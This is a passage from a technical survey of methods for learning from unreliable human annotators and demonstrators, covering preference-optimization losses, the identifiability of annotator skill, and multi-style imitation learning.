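| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO improves on the standard loss in all eight cases, by 3.4 points on average and 7.0 at most, but label smoothing beats RE-PO in two of them.

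The training data don't record who labeled what, so Cao and colleagues treated every label as the work of one virtual annotator with a single reliability. Their method discounts labels that are implausible under the policy, and none of these gains comes from telling annotators apart.

The 7.0-point gain also depends on the settings. DPO on Mistral achieved it with a starting reliability of 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.1$. Changing either value reduced the gain to between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and Cao and colleagues chose the settings based on results from the same benchmark. Under the theorem, every starting point leads to the same reliability, but the trained policies evidently differ.

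RE-PO has to turn each loss into a probability before it can compute weights. IPO uses a squared loss, but the paper's formula produces DPO's logistic loss with a different scale. IPO's gains could therefore come from the change in loss as well as the weighting.

MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 human annotators, provides a more relevant test. RE-PO estimated a separate reliability for each annotator and raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. The gains were about as large with a different judge. Most estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but some were much lower. However, this experiment compares RE-PO only with plain DPO. A run with one shared reliability would show how much of the improvement depends on knowing which annotator gave each label.

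### Losses that need no annotator identity

Other methods change the loss without modeling annotators at all. rDPO, as Cao and colleagues describe it, constructs an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels, and needs to know the overall noise rate $\varepsilon$ in advance. The standard correction of this kind is

$$\tilde L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w \succ y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l \succ y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

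If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped at random, the average of $\tilde L$ equals the loss on the true labels. However, the correction works only on average. With 20% noise, a label to which the policy assigns probability 0.2 has a gradient weight of 1.13, compared with 0.80 under DPO. Wrong labels therefore get more weight than they would under DPO, and the method relies on correct labels elsewhere to cancel their effect.

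Hölder-DPO doesn't need the noise rate. Its loss is "redescending", meaning a label's influence shrinks toward zero as the label becomes more extreme. RE-PO's push shrinks in the same way, as the 0.01 column in the table above shows.

Cao and colleagues ran rDPO and Hölder-DPO on the data without annotator identities. On Mistral, rDPO scored 28.1% and Hölder-DPO 30.1%, compared with 28.5% for plain DPO. On Llama, they scored 37.3% and 39.3%, both below plain DPO's 40.8%. RE-PO did better on both models, but it used a single virtual annotator and so also had no identities to work with, which means the comparison can't show that identities help. The comparison also comes from the developers of one of the three methods.

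### RGPO: votes, ties and contested pairs

When several people label each pair, a method can estimate their reliability from their votes before any policy training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this with RGPO in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Annotators vote for answer A, answer B or a tie, and RGPO fits a three-category Dawid-Skene confusion matrix to each annotator. A full matrix can represent someone who votes for a tie whenever the choice is hard.

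RGPO then takes the most probable true label for each pair and discards the pairs whose label is a tie. The reliability $q_j$ of annotator $j$ is the average of their three probabilities of a correct answer. For each remaining pair, RGPO weights the votes for A and B by $q_j$, computes the entropy $H$ of the weighted shares in bits, and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

$$\tilde s = \tfrac12\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)+1\right].$$

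With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50. A 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51, so DPO no longer weights it the same as a 5–0 vote.

Reliability has little effect on this second weight. Suppose three annotators with $q = 0.5$ choose A and two with $q = 0.8$ choose B. If each person's errors are spread evenly and the three labels are equally common, the Dawid-Skene step assigns an 88% probability to B being better. But the weighted shares are 48% for A and 52% for B, so RGPO gives the pair almost the lowest possible weight.

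#### What RGPO improved

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on every combination of three losses, two models and two datasets, with three benchmark scores for each combination. Of the 36 scores, 32 rose and four fell slightly. They report 15 of the improvements as statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO.

On MultiPref with Llama-3-8B, RGPO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. On the HelpSteer2 data, SimPO reduced Llama's uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. RGPO raised this to 25.6%, which is still worse than not training on these data.

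Most of the benefit comes from estimating the labels. Without that step, the length-corrected win rate on MultiPref was 35.8%, about the same as plain DPO. Without the entropy weights, it was 37.5%.

The estimated labels also tie on 29% of MultiPref pairs, compared with 12% under simple averaging, so RGPO trains on a smaller set with fewer doubtful pairs. Some of its advantage may come from this filtering. Huang and colleagues tried removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence, but this reached only 36.1%. A closer test would drop the most evenly split pairs under plain voting until the two training sets were the same size.

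#### Reliability estimates for the same annotators

RGPO's average reliability on MultiPref is 0.65, while most of RE-PO's estimates for the same dataset are close to 1. The two methods measure reliability differently. RGPO compares each annotator with the other annotators and counts a missed tie as an error. RE-PO compares annotators with the policy being trained on their labels, and a policy that fits those labels closely will make all the annotators look reliable.

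RGPO's lowest scores, below 0.4, belong mainly to people who labeled very few pairs, so a score in that range is weak evidence that the person is careless.

HelpSteer2 doesn't include annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated all annotations in the same list position as the work of one person. The estimated reliabilities of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and they argue that such differences make position a useful substitute for identity. The differences could equally reflect how the dataset's creators ordered or collected the annotations. The gains on HelpSteer2 show that RGPO can help without true identities, but they don't show that it identified better annotators.

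### PEBS: different uses of a rating scale

Some preference datasets also contain scores, and people use scales differently. One rater's scores may all fall between 60 and 80, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps a shared reward model $\hat r$ and fits a line for each rater $j$:

$$\text{score}_{ji} = a_j\,\hat r(x_{ji}) + b_j + \text{noise}.$$

A line fitted to six ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each rater's slope toward the population average $a_{\text{pop}}$:

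$$a_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,a_j + (1-\omega_j)\,a_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{v}{v+V_j},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the true slopes between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Someone with few ratings has a large $V_j$ and ends up near the average. PEBS treats the offsets $b_j$ in the same way.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a collection of ratings from people in 75 countries, using 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each. The typical error in predicting a rater's held-out scores was 25.52 points with one line fitted to all raters, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with PEBS, which is 8.58% lower than with the single line. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%.

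Most of the PRISM gain has little to do with reliability. Adjusting only the offsets, which describe how generous a rater is, reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the slopes. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values, so a shallow slope may not indicate a careless rater.

PEBS also can't change which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer, because a line with a positive slope preserves the order, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%. The method helps only where the size of a score matters. On MultiPref, whose judgments are ordered choices rather than continuous scores, the error fell by just 0.47%.

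Shrinkage increased the prediction error for 28.1% of raters, and with only three ratings per person it did worse than a single shared line. Raj recommends waiting until each person has five ratings. Shrinkage hurts people with few ratings and unusual opinions the most, because PEBS moves their estimates furthest toward the average.

### What carries over to demonstrations

RE-PO has the same likelihood as ILEED with two actions, so ILEED's central calculation applies directly. RE-PO also shares ILEED's risk of a policy reinforcing its own mistakes.

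Comparisons are easier to check than demonstrations, though, because a developer can show the same pair to ten people, while two demonstrators almost never reach exactly the same state. Chen and colleagues point out that pairs on which more than ten annotators vote and at least 90% agree can serve as test questions for other annotators. The closest equivalent for demonstrations would be to reset a robot to the same starting position for each operator, but their recordings would diverge after the first few steps.

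The annotator's choice also doesn't affect which pair comes next, so careless raters, unlike careless drivers, don't make their own task harder. With only two options, knowing that an answer is wrong identifies the right one, so Crowd-BT can use a consistently mistaken rater's answers. Knowing that a demonstrator steered the wrong way is less informative because many other angles remain possible.

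*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds explicit rater quality to the Bradley-Terry model and uses simple EM updates. A method of this kind requires data that show which judgments came from the same person, but many public preference datasets, as Huang and colleagues note, don't release annotator identities. Demonstration datasets sometimes include the equivalent information; Robomimic, for example, preserves enough to separate its operators.

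Methods such as CAIL also use both demonstrations and preference data, weighting the demonstrations with the help of a ranking of a few trajectories. If several people of unequal reliability supply that ranking, Crowd-BT could first combine their comparisons.

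## When skill can be identified without quality labels

ILEED, IRLEED and LEOS-IL all estimate skill from recordings that nobody has graded. Some sets of recordings don't contain enough information for this, however good the algorithm is. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. If two values fit equally well, the estimate depends on the starting point of training or a built-in assumption, and more recordings won't help.

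### Recovering accuracy from agreement

Labeling is the most favorable case for identifying skill without quality labels. Suppose three annotators answer the same yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, and the correct answer is yes for half of the questions. Annotator $j$ is right with probability $a_j$, whether the correct answer is yes or no. The annotator's edge, $e_j = 2a_j - 1$, is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right.

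Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. Rescaling their agreement rate in the same way gives an agreement score:

$$s_{ij} = 2\big[a_ia_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\big] - 1 = e_i e_j.$$

We can measure $s_{ij}$ without knowing any true answers. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The three pairs agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of the questions, so $s_{12} = 0.48$, $s_{13} = 0.16$ and $s_{23} = 0.12$. Multiplying the two scores that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the other one leaves only that annotator's edge:

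$$|e_1| = \sqrt{\frac{s_{12}\,s_{13}}{s_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12}} = 0.8.$$

The same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.2 for the others, but the agreement rates don't determine whether all three values are positive or all three are negative. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, because three people who are usually wrong can agree as often as three who are usually right.

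Two annotators aren't enough to identify skill. An agreement score of 0.48 fits two annotators who are right 90% and 80% of the time, but it also fits one who is always right and one who is right 74% of the time. Three annotators aren't enough either if one of them guesses, because two of the three pairwise scores are then zero and the formula for the other two annotators' skill divides zero by zero.

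These results also assume unlimited data. With 100 questions, the standard error of an agreement score is about 0.1, almost as large as the smallest score in the example. With 10,000 questions, it is about 0.01.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2014) extends this reasoning to many annotators who may be better at recognizing one answer than the other. The covariance between two annotators then has the same product form, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every pair and depends on how often the true answer is yes. If we don't know how often that is, we can use the covariances to rank the annotators but not to estimate their accuracies.

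A theorem about three-way tables that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 gives a sufficient condition for identifying annotators' skill in the Dawid-Skene model with $K$ categories. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest $r$ for which every set of $r$ rows is linearly independent. If the Kruskal ranks of three annotators' confusion matrices add up to at least $2K+2$, and every category occurs, the answers determine all three matrices, except for the names of the categories. With three categories, three annotators with full-rank matrices have a total of 9, which exceeds the required 8. If one annotator can't tell two of the categories apart, that person's Kruskal rank drops to 1 and the total to 7, so the theorem no longer applies.

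Demonstrations are different because the hidden answer stays the same from one visit to the next. At the blind junction, braking is always right, and Ana and Ben decide independently, so their agreement rate adds no information beyond their separate braking rates. If we assume that the optimal policy always takes the same action there, Ana's 90% braking rate still gives an edge of 0.8 in one direction or the other. ILEED drops that assumption, which makes the level of skill ambiguous.

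### Scale: a noisy expert or a random policy

Suppose that there are two actions and the optimal policy picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Two demonstrators have expertise levels of 0.8 and 0.5, so under ILEED's model they take the first action 82% and 70% of the time. An optimal policy of (1, 0) with levels of 0.64 and 0.40 gives the same two rates:

$$0.8\times0.9 + 0.10 = 0.64\times1 + 0.18 = 0.82,$$
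$$0.5\times0.9 + 0.25 = 0.40\times1 + 0.30 = 0.70.$$

Every policy between (0.82, 0.18) and (1, 0) fits the data equally well. The data determine which demonstrator is more skilled and the ratio of their skill levels, 1.6, but not the levels themselves. Whether a rule such as "drop everyone below 0.5" removes the weaker demonstrator therefore depends on which of these policies is chosen. A learner that always takes the most probable action behaves the same under all of them, but one that samples its actions takes the first action between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the policy.

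With continuous actions, ILEED's model divides the policy's variance by the expertise level, so halving the variance and every expertise level leaves the fit unchanged. Repeating this can shrink the estimated levels toward zero.

#### Lemma 3.4

Beliaev and colleagues prove that the true policy attains the lowest possible loss, but other policies may attain it too. Their Lemma 3.4 gives conditions under which only the true policy does.

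The proof starts from the ambiguity above. Another policy fits perfectly only if, in each state $s_k$, it is a sharper or softer version of the true policy and every demonstrator's level there changes by the same factor $C_k$. ILEED can't always change the levels this way because it computes each one from a vector of skills the state requires. If one state's vector is a combination of others', a demonstrator's levels in those other states determine their level in that one.

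Suppose a junction has the vector (1, 0), parking has (0, 1), and parking at a junction has (1, 1). A demonstrator's log-odds in the combined state must then equal the sum of their log-odds in the two simple states. A demonstrator with a level of 0.8 in both simple states has 0.94 in the combined state, and one with 0.5 in both has 0.5 there too. Replacing the policy (0.9, 0.1) with (1, 0) in the simple states lowers the two demonstrators' levels there to 0.64 and 0.40, which implies levels of 0.76 and 0.31 in the combined state. The first demonstrator's level in the combined state has then fallen by a factor of 1.24 and the second's by 1.63. No single policy can compensate for both changes, so the replacement no longer fits.

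Other factors in the simple states might still work. The lemma therefore requires that every state $s_0$ has a vector of the form $f(s_0) = \sum_k \alpha_k f(s_k)$, and that no constants with $C_0 \neq 1$ satisfy

$$\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_0)}{C_0}\right) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_k\,\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_k)}{C_k}\right)$$

for every demonstrator $i$, where $\sigma^{-1}$ turns a level into log-odds. Each additional demonstrator adds an equation without adding an unknown, so a larger group makes an accidental solution less likely.

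Under these conditions, the lemma shows that the exact optimal policy can be recovered without quality labels. But it assumes that we know the true state vectors, which ILEED has to learn along with everything else. It also assumes that errors follow ILEED's noise model, that the policy network can represent the optimal policy, and that every demonstrator sometimes visits every state.

The lemma doesn't cover the simpler version of ILEED, which gives each demonstrator one skill level for all states. Every state then has the same skill vector, and a single factor can rescale all the levels. The scale would be fixed if one demonstrator were perfect and the optimal policy never took one of the actions in some state. A softer policy would then require raising the perfect demonstrator's level above 1, and a sharper one would require a negative probability for the unused action.

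#### Order is easier than level

Beliaev and colleagues treat the increasing order of ILEED's chess estimates as the result of the experiment. The estimates are all above 0.92, but this doesn't show that weak players choose well 92% of the time.

Even ranking demonstrators by skill requires their skill levels to differ enough. "Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" compares two groups of simulated demonstrators with the same average expertise on the Obstacles grid world. ILEED ranked the group with expertise levels from 0.05 to 0.95 without error, and its policy earned a reward of 0.86. For the group with levels from 0.15 to 0.85, the ranking loss was 0.27 and the reward was 0.73. The paper suggests that better rankings go with better policies, but the wider group's best demonstrator was also more skilled, which alone could explain the higher reward.

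LEOS-IL also has a scale problem. If two demonstrators behave optimally 90% and 10% of the time, we could fit the same data with levels of 1 and 0 by calling everything the better one does "optimal" and everything the other does "suboptimal". Pan and colleagues rule this out by assuming anchor points, which are recorded state-action pairs that certainly came from the optimal policy and others that certainly didn't. This assumption is plausible when a trained robot and a stumbling one reach very different states, but less so when two operators both put the nut on the rod.

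In their low-expertise test on the ant task, the skill estimates were too high, but the estimated gaps between demonstrators were nearly right. The scoring network had marked about 11% of the suboptimal pairs as optimal, which raised every demonstrator's estimate by almost the same amount.

### Direction: which behavior is the good one

If we swap the names of LEOS-IL's two behaviors, optimal and suboptimal, and replace every expertise level $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$, the model predicts the same data. Demonstrators who are optimal 5% to 15% of the time then appear optimal 85% to 95% of the time, and the ranking reverses. This is the same ambiguity as the undetermined sign in the agreement calculation.

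Pan and colleagues compare learning without labels to clustering, which can separate two groups but can't identify which is good. To determine this, they ask an expert to check the predicted labels of a few state-action pairs, and they flip all the labels if most of the checked ones are wrong.

The main experiments use five queries, but one did about as well. On the ant task, the final policy's return was 5,810 with one query and 5,932 with five when expertise was low, and 5,434 and 6,085 when expertise ranged widely. Extra queries only make a wrong flip less likely, and a wrong flip would train the robot to imitate the bad behavior, so the lower returns with one query probably reflect ordinary variation between runs.

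A few extra queries still reduce the risk of error when the labels are less accurate. If the scoring network labels 90% of the pairs correctly, one randomly chosen query gives the wrong direction 10% of the time, while the majority of five does so less than 1% of the time. Both figures assume that the expert answers correctly.

ILEED doesn't allow negative expertise, so it doesn't have this exact tie. But with one Ana and two Cleos, it favors the wrong direction instead of leaving the two tied.

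### Aim against error

When Beliaev and Pedarsani derive IRLEED's gradients, they combine the shared reward $\theta$ with each person's bias $\epsilon_i$ and precision $\beta_i$ into one vector:

$$u_i = \beta_i(\theta + \epsilon_i).$$

The likelihood depends on nothing else, so adding any vector $\delta$ to $\theta$ and subtracting it from every $\epsilon_i$ leaves the fit unchanged. With three demonstrators and two reward features, the model has 11 unknowns, but even unlimited data can determine at most six numbers.

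At the junction, with every precision set to 1, Ana behaves as if braking were worth 2.2 more than coasting, and Cleo as if it were worth 2.2 less. Their recordings would be the same if the true difference were 2.2 and only Cleo were biased, by −4.4, if it were −2.2 and only Ana were biased, by 4.4, or if it were zero and both were biased.

Precision is no easier to identify. Suppose braking is truly worth 1 more than coasting and a driver brakes 73% of the time. She may have a precision of 1 and no bias, or she may have a precision of 2.2 and undervalue braking by about 0.55, so that she perceives a difference of only 0.45. Both explanations fit the same data, but a careless driver who values braking correctly would need different training from a careful driver who slightly undervalues it.

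Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward isn't the only solution and that they can't guarantee recovering it. With the precisions fixed, assuming that the biases average to zero would leave only one solution, but this assumption fails when most people's biases lean the same way.

### Can simplicity settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to determine whether Ana wants to avoid a crash or wants to crash and keeps failing, even though the first explanation sounds simpler.

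They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's competence and biases. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, they assume that the learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ and the environment perfectly. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the behavior if $p(R) = \pi$.

Their first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. The same is true for a group of demonstrators. If each demonstrator's planner always outputs that person's own policy, any shared reward fits, so adding demonstrators doesn't help identify the reward unless we restrict their planners.

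The learner can end up with large regret, which is the return its policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Whatever policy the learner adopts, its regret under some compatible reward is at least half the largest possible, a bound that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work on corrupted rewards. We can see why by comparing $R$ with $-R$. A policy that earns $V$ under $R$ has regret $V_{\max} - V$ under $R$ and $V - V_{\min}$ under $-R$. These add up to $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$, so at least one is half of that or more.

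#### Short programs for strange people

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They then construct three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person:

- The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ as a fixed rule.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for everything else.
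- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for everything else.

Given a program for $\pi$, each of the strange pairs takes only a few extra instructions to write. Running any compatible pair's planner on its reward produces $\pi$, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. The strange pairs are therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest compatible pair. This argument requires a programming language that can express these basic operations briefly, because a language could be designed to encode any chosen pair in a very short program.

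The planner $-p$ treats every reward as its negative. If $(p, R)$ is compatible with the demonstrator's behavior, so is $(-p, -R)$, and the two pairs are about equally complex. For example, a competent driver who wants safety and a perfectly incompetent one who wants to crash would both drive safely, and their descriptions are nearly the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably longer than the strange ones, because a reasonable description has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full description would have to quantify that effect for chocolate and for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. Nobody has yet found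 a simple procedure for separating preferences from biases.

#### Replies to the argument

The conjecture is the weakest step. Its supporting arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behavior is complex too. If people act by pursuing goals with a flawed planner, describing that process could be the shortest way to generate their behavior, and the strange pairs, which start from a program for the behavior, would be slightly longer. The best reply to this objection is that the reasonable pair contains extra information about which actions are mistakes. It must be longer unless some short rule can identify those mistakes from the behavior, and no such rule is known.

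A broader objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. We could describe the universe with no initial conditions and one law listing everything that happens, yet simplicity still seems to guide physicists well. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use either description, while someone inferring preferences needs the correct split even when they can already predict every action. But physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need the right laws.

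Two explanations that are "about equally complex" can still differ greatly in probability. A simplicity prior commonly halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit, so a planner-reward pair that is 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less probable. Reversing both the planner and the reward makes the program slightly longer, so a strict preference for short programs might reject the reversed pair. But whether it does depends on the programming language, and a difference of a few instructions in an arbitrary language is a poor basis for deciding what a driver wants.

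The impossibility result holds when no assumptions are made, but methods for learning from demonstrations already avoid it by restricting the planner. IRLEED allows only Boltzmann choices with $\beta_i \ge 0$, which excludes the driver who tries to crash and fails. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions, because the restrictions can't be derived from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's aims, so they must share some of these assumptions too.

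### Assumptions that break the ties

Each of the following assumptions removes at least one of the ambiguities, but each can also fail in ordinary data.

- **Everyone is better than chance.** This fixes the direction, and ILEED's nonnegative expertise levels and IRLEED's nonnegative precisions build in versions of it. It fails for anyone with a consistently wrong aim, such as Cleo.
- **Most people are better than chance.** This weaker version tolerates a few people who are usually wrong. Suppose that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two are right 10% of the time. The agreement scores are −0.64, −0.64 and 0.64, which also fit one person who is right 10% of the time and two who are right 90% of the time. The assumption then selects the wrong solution.
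- **A few labels are available.** One correct label can be enough to fix the direction, but fixing the level takes more. Estimating a person's 90% accuracy with a standard error of five percentage points takes 36 labeled items. Labels on easy cases also say little about aims, because Ana and Cleo would probably behave alike on an empty road.
- **Task success is visible.** This can show which behavior works without an expert. It doesn't help with robomimic, where every human demonstration in the multi-human set succeeds. Success is also a noisy measure. If one operator succeeds 90% of the time and another 70%, the expected difference after 20 attempts each is only about 1.6 standard errors. And success has to cover everything we care about: if it means arriving on time, Cleo may score higher than Ana.

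The agreement calculation also depends on independent errors. This assumption is the easiest to violate without noticing.

### When people make the same mistakes

Under the agreement formula, annotator 1 gets a higher rating than annotator 2 exactly when annotator 1 agrees with annotator 3 more often than annotator 2 does. The formula therefore counts anything that makes annotators agree, including a shared mistake, as skill.

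Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the weaker two agree with each other on 52% of the questions, and each agrees with the best annotator on 58%. If the weaker two share enough mistakes to raise their agreement by six percentage points, to 58%, the formula gives all three annotators an accuracy of 70%. If the weaker two copy each other on every question, the formula gives them an accuracy of 100% and the best annotator 58%.

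A fourth annotator makes some of these problems visible. With independent errors, the scores must satisfy

$$s_{12}\,s_{34} = s_{13}\,s_{24} = s_{14}\,s_{23},$$

because all three products equal $e_1e_2e_3e_4$. If two of the four copy each other, the equality generally fails.

The check can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose three people learn a task from the same instructor, who is wrong about 30% of the questions. They reproduce the instructor's answer 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, with independent slips. Their agreement scores are again 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so the formula gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, but their true accuracies are 66%, 62% and 54%. Adding more students of the same instructor wouldn't change these estimates or cause any check to fail.

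Robot operators who learned from the same training video can make the same mistakes. If IRLEED assumes that biases average to zero across demonstrators, it would count these shared mistakes as part of the true reward.

The formula can underestimate the accuracy of an independent expert. Suppose a fourth person learned the task elsewhere and is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the instructor's. This person agrees with the students less than the first two students agree with each other, and the formula estimates the expert's accuracy at 66%. The equality above still holds, so it doesn't expose the problem. A second independent expert would break the equality, which would show that there are two groups but not which one is right.

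## When a different style or preference looks like low skill

Methods that infer skill from agreement overrate demonstrators who share a mistake and underrate good demonstrators who do the task in an unusual way.

### Seven drivers pass on the left, three on the right

Ten drivers record equally many passes around an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. Seven of them go left 95% of the time, and the other three go right 95% of the time. Both sides are equally safe, so all ten are equally skilled. Now fit the version of ILEED with one expertise level $\rho_i$ per driver. If the policy goes left with probability $p$, driver $i$ goes left with probability

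$$P_i(\text{left}) = \rho_i\,p + \frac{1-\rho_i}{2}.$$

If the policy always goes left ($p = 1$), matching the seven requires $\rho + (1-\rho)/2 = 0.95$, which gives a level of $\rho = 0.9$. The other three go left only 5% of the time, but the lowest probability the formula can give is 50%, at $\rho = 0$. The best fit for them is therefore random choice, although they are exactly as consistent as the seven.

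The average loss per action is then $0.7 \times 0.199 + 0.3 \times 0.693 = 0.35$. The alternatives fit worse:

| Policy | Level of the seven | Level of the three | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Left 68%, right 32% (cloning) | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

"Always right" loses only because it writes off seven drivers instead of three. The size of each group decides who counts as an expert, and safety never enters the calculation. (A policy that goes left 95% of the time, with the seven at a level of 1, fits as well as the first row. This is the scale ambiguity again, and the three stay at zero.)

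### When the wrong rating does harm

At the obstacle itself, the mistake is harmless. A policy that always goes left gets past safely.

The harm comes from using the same rating elsewhere. Suppose the obstacle accounts for a fifth of each driver's recordings, every state offers two actions, and all ten drivers take the correct action 95% of the time everywhere else. The best fit then rates the seven drivers at 0.91 and the other three at 0.86, and the policy goes left at the obstacle 72% of the time. This error is mild, but if the obstacle accounts for half of the recordings, the three drivers' ratings drop to zero and the policy learns nothing from them anywhere. If only those three recorded mountain roads, the policy has no usable data for those roads.

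The full version of ILEED could limit the error by giving the three drivers a low skill level at the obstacle and a high one elsewhere, if its state vectors distinguish the two situations. Even then, a policy that always goes left would fail if roadworks closed the left side. A company that used the ratings to decide which drivers to keep would also dismiss three good ones.

### Policies with several modes

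A policy with two separate peaks avoids the crash that averaging left and right would cause, but it doesn't fix the ratings. The policy in the table could already put probability on both sides, and the maximum likelihood solution was still to go left.

What helps is a hidden style $z_i$ for each driver, with a separate policy for each style:

$$\pi_i(a) = \rho_i\,\pi_{z_i}(a) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{2}.$$

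With two styles, all ten drivers get a skill level of 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.20. Some extensions of GAIL also use a hidden variable to represent several strategies, as Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) mention in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*.

The same model fails when one driver like Ana and two like Cleo approach the blind junction. It finds a braking style and a coasting style and rates all three drivers at 0.8. When styles are hidden, the model rates consistent drivers as skilled, even if they are consistently wrong. If it has one style per driver, it can rate every driver as perfect.

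### A shared task reward and personal strategies

Chen, Paleja and colleagues' own method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), puts the styles into the reward. Tennis players all want to win the point, but some rush the net and others wait for a mistake. MSRD therefore writes the reward behind strategy $i$ as

$$R^{(i)} = R^{(0)} + \alpha_i \tilde R^{(i)},$$

where $R^{(0)}$ is the task reward that everyone shares and $\tilde R^{(i)}$ is a preference for playing in a particular way. It trains a reward network for each strategy with AIRL, trains another network for the shared reward, and penalizes differences between the two.

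In our example, a successful method would learn a shared reward for getting past the obstacle and strategy rewards for the choice of side. The training objective averages within each strategy before adding the strategies up, so the seven don't outweigh the three.

MSRD can also use data that other methods would discard. Chen, Paleja and colleagues cite earlier work on airline pilots, who flew the same flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from one recording and ignore the rest.

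Like MSRD, IRLEED adds a personal term to a shared reward, but it removes that term as a bias instead of keeping it as a preference. MSRD keeps the term because it assumes that every demonstration is near-optimal at the task. It also needs the data sorted by strategy in advance. Both assumptions suit the ten drivers, but the first is false for Ana and the Cleos, so MSRD would treat coasting through a blind junction as a preference.

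Chen, Paleja and colleagues report that the learned task reward correlated strongly with the true one in tests on two simulated control tasks and a table-tennis robot. They generated the simulated strategies with a procedure designed to produce different ways of doing the same task, so these tests provide little evidence about demonstrators who are simply bad at the task.

Its successor, FLAIR, tries to model a new demonstration as a mixture of policies it has already learned. According to *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022), this approach needed 77% fewer practice episodes than AIRL and 79% fewer than MSRD to model demonstrations equally well. The comparison leaves out three of AIRL's ten policies and four of MSRD's, which did not match FLAIR's performance within 10,000 episodes, so it probably understates the reduction.

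In a larger test, FLAIR learned from 100 demonstrations made by randomly mixing five policies. It ended up with 17, 10 and 6 strategies on three tasks, far fewer than 100 but more than the original five. FLAIR adds a strategy when its existing ones don't explain a demonstration well enough. By that criterion alone, it could add one for a demonstration that was merely clumsy.

### Compatibility with the current policy

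*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) measures whether a new demonstration fits the policy trained so far, not which demonstrator is better. In familiar states, a demonstration is compatible if its actions are similar to the policy's. In unfamiliar states, every action counts as compatible because there is nothing to conflict with. Gandhi and colleagues use this measure to filter recordings and to guide new operators while they record.

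The measure flags drivers who pass on the opposite side from the first driver recorded. Among the ten drivers, those are the three who pass on the right if the first passes on the left, and otherwise the seven who pass on the left. Likewise, it would flag Ana if Cleo had recorded first. Because the score depends on who recorded first, a low score shouldn't count as evidence of low skill.

Aiming for one style can still make sense, because pooling demonstrations from two good operators hurt the policies that Guo and colleagues trained on Square. Compatibility is most useful before recording, when asking someone to keep left takes almost no effort. Filtering for it after recording discards good data.

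### Evidence of success

Only evidence about outcomes can show that choosing right is as good as choosing left. With that evidence, we can also compare the two behaviors directly, without first rating the demonstrators.

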